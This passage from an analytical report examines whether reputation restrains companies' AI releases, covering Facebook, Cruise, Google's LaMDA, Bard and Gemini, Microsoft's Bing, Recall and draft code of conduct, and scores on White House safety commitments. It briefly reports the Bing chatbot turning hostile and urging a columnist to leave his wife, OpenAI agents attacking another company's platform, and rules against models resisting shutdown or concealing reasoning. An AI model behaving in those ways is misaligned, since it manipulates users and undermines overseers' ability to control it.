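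Méndez-Suárez and colleagues examined 31 fines of more than €450,000 under Europe's data protection law from 2020 to 2022, which they treat as penalties for unethical AI. They conclude that some companies come to see a fine as worth paying. However, they list a €17 million fine on Facebook's parent in September 2021 and a €225 million fine on WhatsApp in March 2022, when Ireland's regulator announced the WhatsApp fine first. An event study that uses the wrong dates will tend to find no effect, even if investors reacted. The paper's review of earlier work on corporate scandals is more useful, and puts the usual short-term loss at 1% to 2%.

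### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's shares closed at $185 on 16 March, just before the reports, and at $152 on 27 March, a fall of 18%. The S&P 500 fell by 5% over the same days, so a rough event study would attribute 12 or 13 percentage points to the scandal, about ten times the loss from an ordinary data breach.

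By 10 May Facebook's shares were back above $185. Users had hardly reacted. According to the company's quarterly reports, 1.40 billion people used the service each day at the end of 2017, 1.45 billion in the first quarter of 2018 and 1.52 billion at the end of that year. In the United States and Canada, where the scandal received heavy coverage, daily users stayed at around 185 million throughout. Advertisers, who are Facebook's paying customers, spent more, and revenue grew by 37% in 2018, to about $56 billion.

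A slower loss is harder to rule out. On 26 July 2018 Facebook's shares fell by 19% after the company warned that it would spend more on security and that revenue growth would slow, partly because it was giving users more choice over privacy. Daily users in Europe had just dropped from 282 million to 279 million. Part of these losses may have been a delayed effect of Cambridge Analytica, which an event study of March would have missed. But a strict new European privacy law had also come into force in May, and Facebook was running out of people in rich countries who didn't already have an account.

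Other breaches at Facebook seem to have mattered less. Foecking and colleagues (2021), discussed by Méndez-Suárez and colleagues, found that data breaches had no significant effect on its share price. Investors can react strongly to one breach at a company even if they ignore most of the others.

Investors and customers can react differently to a breach of trust, as they did with Facebook in the spring of 2018. Investors sold their shares because they feared that users would leave or that governments would act. When the users stayed, the investors came back. The American government eventually fined the company $5 billion in 2019, but that counts as legal liability rather than reputational damage.

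### Cruise after its crash

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, did not recover. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, and soon afterwards it recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. The chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed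 to expand.

California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road before passengers had the chance to abandon the company. Losing a permit is a legal sanction, and a company can lose one while its customers are still happy, so Cruise's collapse doesn't prove that customers punish unsafe AI.

Trust still played a part. The department accused Cruise of not showing it the full video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A regulator that believed the company's account would have had less reason to suspend it so abruptly. Nobody had ordered Cruise to stop outside California, but it paused there too, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. General Motors' later withdrawal partly fits the definition of a reputational penalty, because a partner had lost confidence in the business, although the robotaxi service was losing so much money that it might have closed anyway.

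Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi service, kept its permits and opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Many people there were evidently still willing to ride in a driverless car. The two companies' cars were easy to tell apart, which may be why Waymo received so little of the blame.

An event study would not show how much of the loss was due to damaged trust. Cruise was not publicly traded, and its parent, General Motors, was far larger. On the day California suspended Cruise's permits, General Motors also reported its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike.

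### Does a good record make the loss worse?

Customers expect more of a company they admire, so a failure might shock them more, or they might give the company the benefit of the doubt. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) tested both possibilities on car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and found that makers with better reputations suffered a heavier market penalty. Rhee and Haunschild proposed that the effect also depends on how easily buyers can find a substitute and on whether the maker is a specialist or sells many kinds of car.

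Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, found that goodwill can work like insurance. In their event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003, companies that had engaged in activities to benefit society at large, such as charitable giving, lost less value when the news broke. Their theory is that good works lead people to think well of a company's motives and so judge it less harshly when something goes wrong. Activities that benefited a company's trading partners, including customers, gave no such protection.

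Minor and Morgan explain in *CSR as reputation insurance* why companies might want this kind of protection. A manufacturer can hedge against raw material prices in the futures market, but there is no obvious market for insurance against a damaged reputation, so good works serve as a partial substitute.

The car study and the goodwill study concern different kinds of reputation, so they conflict less than they seem to. The car makers that Rhee and Haunschild studied were known for well-built cars, and a recall is direct evidence against that. The companies in Godfrey's study were known for decent intentions, which people can still believe in after a single lawsuit.

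Microsoft's record, as Suleyman describes it, is largely similar to the car makers', and an AI product that lost customers' documents would contradict it. The recall evidence gives some support to his claim that a company with a long record has more to lose, at least from failures of this sort. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that customers dismiss a proven company's failure as bad luck. However, cars are easier to replace than office software, and every owner learns about a defect through a recall, whereas an AI developer can often keep a lapse secret.

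Charitable goodwill has the opposite effect on incentives. If it reduces a company's losses after a failure, it also lowers the penalty the company expects beforehand. A developer that gives generously to schools and hospitals may be sincere about safety, but its giving also means it has less to lose from carelessness.

### When customers leave

People are more likely to leave when they can see that a failure has hurt them. Someone whose card number is stolen may have to cancel the card, dispute payments and watch the account for months. Most of the people in the Cambridge Analytica data noticed no change in their lives. They might have disapproved of Facebook, but they had not felt any harm that closing their accounts would stop from happening again.

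Customers have even less reason to leave when the harm falls on other people. Allmendinger and colleagues describe criminals who ran fraudulent advertisements on Facebook with faked videos. The victims lost money, but most users and advertisers lost nothing. Companies' disclosures to investors follow a similar pattern. Their filings had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before the incident in 62% of cases where an AI system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 1% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation. American law requires companies to disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. The companies may be breaking that rule, but more likely they don't expect such harms to cost them much.

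Customers also need a better alternative. Facebook's users would have had to persuade their friends to move with them, and two of the most obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp, belonged to Facebook. Business customers have to retrain staff, transfer years of documents and risk something breaking in the process. They will leave only if a failure harms them more than switching would and makes them think the rival is safer. If they conclude that every AI developer is equally careless, they have no reason to switch.

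Many AI products are still easy to switch away from. A programmer can try a different coding assistant in an afternoon, and a business that built its application to work with several models can redirect its traffic almost immediately. Switching gets harder as a company gives an assistant more documents and permissions and forms work habits around it.

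## Did Google and Microsoft hold AI back because they had more to lose?

People can try another search engine in seconds, so a company that depends on search has to keep its users' trust. Late in 2022 Google had a chatbot it would not release, and its executives told staff that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt a start-up. Microsoft, an older company that most large businesses relied on, released its own chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that a long record is not enough to make a company cautious.

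### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google first demonstrated LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021. LaMDA grew out of an earlier chatbot called Meena, and two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire them both.

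In August 2022, Google began letting outsiders try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the app offered structured scenarios rather than open-ended conversation. One scenario was limited to conversations about dogs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At an all-staff Google meeting that December, an employee asked whether keeping LaMDA private had been a "missed opportunity", as Entrepreneur reported. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". CNBC first reported the exchange, and Newsio (2022) carried the story.

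Google executives said the company's technology could do much the same as ChatGPT, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. They worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people doubt Google's other products, above all its search results. Dean said that factual accuracy was especially important for search-like applications, and that bias, toxicity and safety mattered in other applications.

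This is the "more to lose" argument that Suleyman later made for Microsoft, but Dean made it to colleagues who wanted to move faster, when waiting had begun to look damaging. His remark is therefore somewhat better evidence than one made to a journalist. Still, Google had just been beaten to a popular product, and it is more comfortable for an executive to say that the company was careful than to admit it was slow. The Wall Street Journal's account gives Dean's explanation some support, because it suggests that executives were giving similar reasons in private before ChatGPT existed.

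Google was not planning to wait long, either. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told the same meeting that the company had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible".

### Google changes its mind

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that, according to an internal presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", the company would push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It would also look for ways to let development teams conduct their own reviews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was not a neutral observer, but it is difficult to read the word any other way. In the same month Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's subsidiary DeepMind, urged competitors to be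 more careful with powerful AI.

Between early December and January, Google's gain from haste (*s* in the condition for profitable caution) jumped because ChatGPT had given people a possible substitute for search. Google's reputation was worth about as much as before, and the expected reputational penalty had not changed.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional demonstration included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A European telescope had taken the first in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower that day, a loss of about $100 billion, while the S&P 500 fell by 1.1%. The shares had recovered by early April.

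The $100 billion loss may not have confirmed Dean's fears, because Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of Google losing its lead in search. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but its shares barely moved when the engineer Dmitri Brereton pointed them out the following week. Investors seem to have minded Google's mistake mainly as a sign that it was behind. If so, the loss gave Google a reason to hurry rather than to take care.

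Some employees thought Google was already moving too fast. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), citing CNBC, reports that one employee called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction" at another staff meeting on 2 March. Another asked why search should be the first application of a model that was poor at keeping to facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it for search.

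Google released Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March and called it an experiment. Bloomberg reported in April that Google's reviewers had judged that Bard wasn't ready because it might cause harm, and that the head of their team had overruled them. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who approved a limited launch.

Bard's separate name and experimental label gave Google another way to protect its reputation. If users believe that Bard is separate from search, a wrong answer from Bard won't make them distrust search. An established company can therefore reduce the expected damage to its reputation by presenting a risky product as separate from its trusted ones, without making the product any safer.

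### The Gemini pictures

Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024, around the time it let the chatbot generate pictures of people. Users soon posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and Pichai told staff that some of its responses were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet's shares fell by 4.4% on 26 February and recovered within about three weeks. Google didn't restore the feature until late August, at first only for paying users.

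Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. The tuning that caused this embarrassment was meant to prevent another kind. In 2015 Google's photo software had labelled two Black people as gorillas, and image generators from several companies had since drawn criticism for stereotypes.

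Withdrawing the feature for six months was a sacrifice that no law required, and nobody had suffered serious harm from the pictures. The episode is good evidence that Google responds to public embarrassment, but we can't infer much from it about how Google would treat a danger that few people could see. A company concerned about its reputation guards against the failures that would look worst, which may not be the most harmful.

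### Other reasons for Google to wait

Dean's explanation competes with at least three others.

Google might have been protecting its advertising income. Search brought in $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer has room for far fewer advertisements than a page of links, so Google would have had reason to delay even a chatbot that never made mistakes.

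Running costs might have discouraged Google from releasing a chatbot. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that giving short AI answers to half of all queries could cost Google an extra $6 billion a year. Alphabet made an operating profit of about $75 billion in 2022, so it could have paid this, though reluctantly. Cost did affect what Google released, since Bard at first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power.

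Alternatively, Google may have held back because its product wasn't ready. Google's researchers reported in their January 2022 paper on LaMDA that the model still did worse than people on safety and on making claims that reliable sources supported. But OpenAI released ChatGPT with similar faults. Dean's answer about reputation would explain why those faults mattered more to Google, so this explanation is partly the same as the reputational one.

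Google's treatment of products that did not threaten search helps separate these explanations. In May 2022 its researchers described Imagen, a system that made pictures from text, but declined to release the code or a public demonstration because of the risk of misuse and harmful stereotypes. OpenAI opened its rival system, DALL-E 2, to everyone that September. Picture generators don't replace search, so protecting advertising income can't explain Google's reluctance. Google also didn't offer its large language models to outside developers until March 2023, almost three years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Developers pay for the computing they use, so running costs explain little of that delay.

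These two cases are easier to explain by reputation or an unfinished product than by commercial considerations. They are also consistent with sincere concern among the researchers, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish from concern for the company's reputation. Internal records would help separate these explanations.

| Explanation for the delay | Records that would support it over the others |
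|---|---|
| Reputation | Reviews in which a model passed its quality tests and executives still refused, because users might come to trust search less |
| Advertising income | Forecasts of lost advertising in the papers for the decision, and quicker approval for AI products that took no traffic from search |
| Running costs | A limit on the cost per answer, with a release soon after costs fell below it |
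| Unfinished product | A pass mark for accuracy that dates from before ChatGPT, with a release once the model reached it |

Google changed its mind in January 2023, as soon as a rival threatened it. The timing shows only that its position in search mattered more to Google than its reasons for waiting, whatever they were. It doesn't show which of the four reasons Google had, or that it never cared about its reputation, because a new threat can outweigh any of those reasons, even a genuine one.

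Concern for its reputation probably contributed to Google's caution while it had little to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, LaMDA had no popular rival, so releasing it would have risked a public failure for almost no gain.

### Microsoft's record on security

Suleyman's claim in 2025 was that Microsoft had earned its reputation by being careful. Its security record is less flattering.

In 2001 two malicious programs, Code Red and Nimda, spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look immediately for alternatives, of which there were several. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, sent all staff a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two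 months while thousands of engineers took training and hunted for flaws.

This was costly restraint, and fear of losing customers was an obvious motive. It supports the idea that concern for its reputation can restrain a large software company when customers can switch to a competitor. However, Microsoft already dominated the market for personal computer software by then, so it can't have won that position through the security practices it adopted afterwards.

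In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge credentials for other people's email accounts. They read email at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary's. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, reported that the intrusion was preventable. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and wrote that the company had drifted away from the principles Gates set out in his memo 22 years earlier.

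Two of the board's findings are relevant to whether outsiders would notice a failure at Microsoft. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it paid extra for detailed activity logs that many customers lacked. Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, later realised it had no evidence for this, and took months to correct it.

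In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had done, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Customers did not desert Microsoft, whose revenue grew by 16% to $245 billion in the year to June 2024. Pressure from the American government probably explains the change better than lost sales do, but the government is also one of Microsoft's most important customers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

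The board's criticism weakens Suleyman's argument because email was one of the products he cited as proof of Microsoft's care. He cited it about twenty months after the board's report on a failure in Microsoft's email.

### From Tay to Recall

Microsoft's first notable chatbot failure was Tay, which it released on Twitter in March 2016, long before ChatGPT. Tay was supposed to learn from conversations, but users fed it abuse, and within 24 hours it was producing racist messages and praising Hitler. Microsoft withdrew Tay and apologised. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. Gizmodo lists Tay among the examples that Google's executives could have cited in support of waiting.

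Despite that experience, Microsoft launched quickly seven years later. It presented the new Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023 and gave a limited number of people access. In long conversations, Bing could become hostile or declare love for the user. In one two-hour exchange that made news around the world, it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers, and began to loosen the limit within days.

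Microsoft had been in a hurry, and some of its managers said so. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the company's ethics and society team that Nadella and the chief technology officer were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft disbanded that team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. According to The New York Times, another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, which would make the harm from a flawed launch seem small compared with the benefit of launching early.

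In June 2024 Microsoft acknowledged to The New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. The board approved the test afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had disclosed the lapse more than a year after it happened.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's instruction to put security first. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds so that users could search what they had seen. Security researchers found that early versions stored these records where other software could easily read them. Microsoft first promised encryption and said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It then removed Recall from the computers that went on sale on 18 June. Microsoft released Recall generally in April 2025, about ten months late.

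Recall is the best example of reputation improving one of Microsoft's AI products. Critics could test the product, the risk fell on the people who would buy it, and Microsoft changed it before most of them had it and before anyone had lost data. But the original design had passed Microsoft's own reviews, so the change depended on outsiders being able to inspect the product, which they usually can't do with an unreleased AI model.

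In September 2025, Microsoft responded to the Israeli military's surveillance by disabling one defence ministry unit's cloud storage and AI services, but it kept its other business with the ministry. The people at risk were not Microsoft's customers, and their treatment became a problem for the company only because of press reports and employee protests. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data, out of respect for privacy. Most business customers would want their supplier to follow that rule, but it also makes this kind of misuse hard for the supplier to find. A reputation for leaving customers' data alone can therefore conflict with a reputation for stopping harmful uses.

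### Limits that Microsoft has promised in advance

Since Suleyman took charge of its AI division, Microsoft has announced several limits before any scandal of its own forced it to. In October 2025 he said that the company would not offer "simulated erotica", unlike OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "Other companies will build that," he added (Fortune, 2025). He called such chatbots potentially very dangerous. The decision fits what business customers expect of Microsoft, so it probably cost it little revenue. Employers that buy office software have no use for an erotic chatbot and might be alarmed to find one.

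The following month Microsoft set up its superintelligence team. Suleyman said that developing AI as fast as possible at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). But Microsoft was not ahead in capability, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the new team as part of an attempt to catch up. Until that autumn, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had also capped the computing power it could use to train a model, which Suleyman told Fortune (2025) was "a big limitation". So the contract, rather than caution, explains at least part of Microsoft's earlier absence from the race.

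The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published on 14 September 2026, is much more specific. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its main rules, as Gibson summarises them, are these:

- Neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can override its red lines, which rule out help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and malicious deepfakes.
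- A model must accept correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- It must stay within the task it was given and not expand its own goals.
- It must keep its reasoning visible and not conceal what it does.
- Any other AI system to which it delegates work must follow rules at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down.

Some of this could cost Microsoft money. Security firms use working attack code to test their defences, and a model that refuses to write it is less useful to them. The rule on visible reasoning may also matter commercially if less readable methods prove cheaper or more capable. But the rules are still a draft. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on them, and by December 2026 it had not had to turn down a sale or delay a model to comply.

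Microsoft had been working on the code for five to six months before releasing it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report. Work therefore began in March or April. The code came out two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan to slow AI development, and in the same week that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Microsoft can't have written it in response to that week's alarm, though it may have chosen the release date because of it. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's platform, and no MAI model had caused a comparable scandal. Microsoft may have wanted customers to be able to tell its models from those of its rivals, as we would expect of a company that shares a reputation with less careful ones.

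Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" in AI development, as Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. But Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft would join a safety agreement other developers were discussing. Anthropic's head of alignment put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity above 10%, an estimate Suleyman dismissed as "not really a helpful frame".

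The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that at the end of November he repeated that developers should not build AI they can't align, called for more safeguards and restrictions, and warned that a model able to roam free might harm humanity. A year earlier he had thought his position was new in the industry, but now Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were themselves proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI is a newcomer, so a company evidently doesn't need a long record to make this sort of statement.

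### Leaders and challengers

In February 2023 Microsoft was 47 years old and Google was 24. If age made companies careful, Google should have moved first.

Their positions in search fit the timing better. Google handled more than 90% of the world's searches and Bing about 3%. Search and news advertising brought in roughly 6% of Microsoft's revenue, while search brought in 57% of Alphabet's. Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in $2 billion a year. Nadella told the Financial Times that profit from search was a bonus for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of it.

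Bing also had little reputation to damage. Someone who got a strange reply from Bing could go back to Google, and their employer would keep using Microsoft's email. So Microsoft had an enormous amount to lose, but that launch put very little of it at risk.

Microsoft was slower with the products its customers depended on. It announced an AI assistant for its office software in March 2023, tried it with 20 business customers, and did not put it on general sale to large businesses until November. Google similarly offered Bard as a separate experiment, then let volunteers try AI answers in search, and gave those answers to all American users in May 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Some answers were still absurd, such as advice to put glue on pizza, and Google quickly restricted the feature.

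Both companies waited longest to add AI to the product that customers trusted most. We can't tell whether Google was protecting trust or advertising, because search was both its most trusted product and where it sold ads. Microsoft's office software is more informative because the assistant didn't threaten existing income there. Microsoft charged an extra $30 a month per user for it, and so had a commercial reason to sell it sooner. Reputation may explain the eight-month wait, although connecting a language model to a company's private documents is also harder than connecting it to a search engine.

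This suggests a narrower version of the "more to lose" argument, in which a company is careful with a product in proportion to the business that the product could damage, and the company's total size or age matters less. If so, Microsoft's record should make it careful with AI that reads customers' email, but is little guide to how careful it will be with a new product that has its own name and few users.

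Market position doesn't explain everything either. By late 2025 Microsoft was a challenger again, this time in building the most capable models, but now it spoke of caution, probably because delay would hurt it less. In 2023 a slow launch would have wasted a rare chance to take business from Google. In 2026 Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models while it developed its own, so its customers would still have something to buy if an MAI model was delayed. A general slowdown would even help it catch up. None of this makes Suleyman insincere, but Microsoft had unusually little to lose by agreeing with him.

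Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and both were responding to the same event. Still, the order in which they acted in 2023 fits the profit each had at stake in search, not the companies' ages.

### Before or after the damage

Most of Microsoft's restraint followed a public failure. Gates wrote his memo after the worms, and Nadella gave his instruction after the theft of government email. Microsoft withdrew Tay after the messages it posted, limited Bing after its strange conversations, and cut off the Israeli unit after press reports. Recall is a partial exception, because researchers embarrassed the company before the product could hurt many people.

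Past embarrassment had probably taught Google to expect more by the time it refused to release LaMDA. That refusal looks like the best case of foresight because the model had not yet done any public damage. But Google had already been through the gorilla labels in 2015, and in 2018 it was criticized for a demonstration in which its software telephoned businesses without making clear that the caller was a machine. BGR notes that Google's AI projects had met resistance years before ChatGPT.

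This record overrepresents restraint that came late, because outsiders seldom hear about products that a company quietly drops. We know about Google's long delay in releasing LaMDA only because the company liked to publish its research and its employees talked to reporters.

The companies gave up little business when they adopted most of the early limits. LaMDA had no popular competitor, erotic chatbots don't suit Microsoft's customers, and the code of conduct is not yet in force. An exception, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described in 2019, is the company's refusal to supply facial recognition to a police force in California. The force wanted to run a scan whenever officers stopped someone. Microsoft turned the contract down because it expected more false matches for women and members of minorities, as the developers had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men. Reputation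 is least likely to produce this kind of restraint, because the people at risk were third parties and a paying customer was waiting. Smith gave human rights as the reason and did not say how much the contract was worth.

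## Do older companies make and keep stronger safety commitments?

Sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the White House under President Biden, which allows a comparison beyond Google and Microsoft. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024. Ten are established companies and five are newcomers. Scale AI, which began in 2016 by preparing training data for other firms, fits neither description well.

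The companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers
- share information about risks
- guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-made sound and pictures
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change

The companies intended to keep their safety commitments until regulation covered much the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

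### How the companies scored

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues did their own check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

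A company earned a point only if the researchers found evidence in its own publications, up to the end of 2024, that it had done what the question asked. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. All sixteen companies had described what their models could do, which also advertises their products. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the American government access to their models for risk assessments.

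The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers some of the same companies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 measures. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

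METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published policies from AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. These conditions matter most here because a policy without them commits a company to testing but not to any costly response to the results.

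The table lists the sixteen signatories from oldest to youngest, followed by xAI, which Elon Musk announced nine days before the first companies signed.

| Company | Founded | Type | White House score | Safety Index, December 2025 | What its frontier safety policy could halt, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1911 | Established | 53% | Not graded | No policy listed |
| Microsoft | 1975 | Established | 73% | Not graded | Release and development |
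| Apple | 1976 | Established | 13% | Not graded | No policy listed |
| Adobe | 1982 | Established | 50%* | Not graded | No policy listed |
| Nvidia | 1993 | Established | 50% | Not graded | Development |
| Amazon | 1994 | Established | 67% | Not graded | Release |
| Google | 1998 | Established | 77% | C | Release and development |
| Salesforce | 1999 | Established | 50% | Not graded | No policy listed |
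| Palantir | 2003 | Established | 37% | Not graded | No policy listed |
| Meta | 2004 | Established | 67% | D | Release and development |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Newcomer | 83% | C+ | Release and development |
| Scale AI | 2016 | Neither | 37% | Not graded | No policy listed |
| Cohere | 2019 | Newcomer | 43% | Not graded | Neither |
| Stability AI | 2019 | Newcomer | 37% | Not graded | No policy listed |
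| Anthropic | 2021 | Newcomer | 80% | C+ | Release and development |
| Inflection | 2022 | Newcomer | 37% | Not graded | No policy listed |
| xAI | 2023 | Newcomer | Did not sign | D | Release |

*The paper prints 37% for Adobe in one place, but its group averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.

### Age tells us almost nothing

Established companies averaged 54% on the White House promises and newcomers averaged 56%. Without Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, the established average rises to 58%, which puts that group ahead.

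Ranking the sixteen companies by age and by score gives a correlation of about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that older companies always score higher. With so few companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.5 for us to be fairly confident that it wasn't due to chance. Age could still have a moderate effect that this sample is too small to detect.

The other two comparisons show no clear advantage for older companies either. In the Safety Index, the two best grades went to newcomers and the worst to Alibaba's cloud business, whose parent was founded in 1999. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, four of the six from established companies include conditions for halting development, as do three of the five from newcomers. The remaining policy belongs to G42, an Emirati technology group that fits neither type. IBM, the oldest company in the table, promised in 2024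 to publish such a policy, but none of the twelve is from IBM.

Whether a company builds the most capable models predicts its score much better than its age does. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of such models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point adds only three percentage points to a score. The gap is more probably due to the leading developers having more to report and more people to write it up. The promises also suited them better, since a company that trains no large models has few model weights to protect.

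Within that group of six, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82% and the four older companies averaged 71%. This counts slightly against the idea that companies with more to lose promise more, although a comparison of two companies with four is too small to be much of a test.

The result changes again with a slightly different group. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien divided the first seven signatories into four established technology giants and three AI labs. On the later scores, the giants lead 71% to 67%, because the third lab is Inflection, which scored 37%. Suleyman was running Inflection when, by his own account, he pushed the other companies to make these promises. He and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, so the low score partly describes a company that had lost the people who made them.

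### Points for publishing

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their scores, which is that they measure what companies disclose. Except for the promise on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance, so Apple's score of 13% might mean that it did very little or that it is secretive.

Ratings based on what companies disclose are just as likely to overstate their security. Microsoft was rated one of the three best companies at protecting model weights because it described a secure research environment and limits on who could enter it. In April of the same year, the Cyber Safety Review Board had called its security culture inadequate. The board was investigating the theft of email rather than models, but customers would be unwise to treat the two as unrelated.

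Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, because it had made the team's assessments part of its pre-launch process. Bloomberg had reported, however, that the head of Google's reviewers overruled her team's judgement that Bard wasn't ready. A company earns the point for having a written process, whether or not managers follow the team's assessments. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to give credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted in ways that contradicted them.

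The promise to label AI-made sound and pictures scored highest. Fourteen companies got full marks for it, but many of them did so without any effort because they had no models that produced either.

The Safety Index panel considers how models behave in tests as well as what companies have put in writing. But its grades still depend heavily on what companies publish and how they answer a questionnaire, so a company that cooperates with outsiders has an advantage over an equally careful one that says nothing. METR records whether a policy contains a given clause, which the company can later rewrite, and doesn't grade compliance.

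### Anthropic's promise to stop

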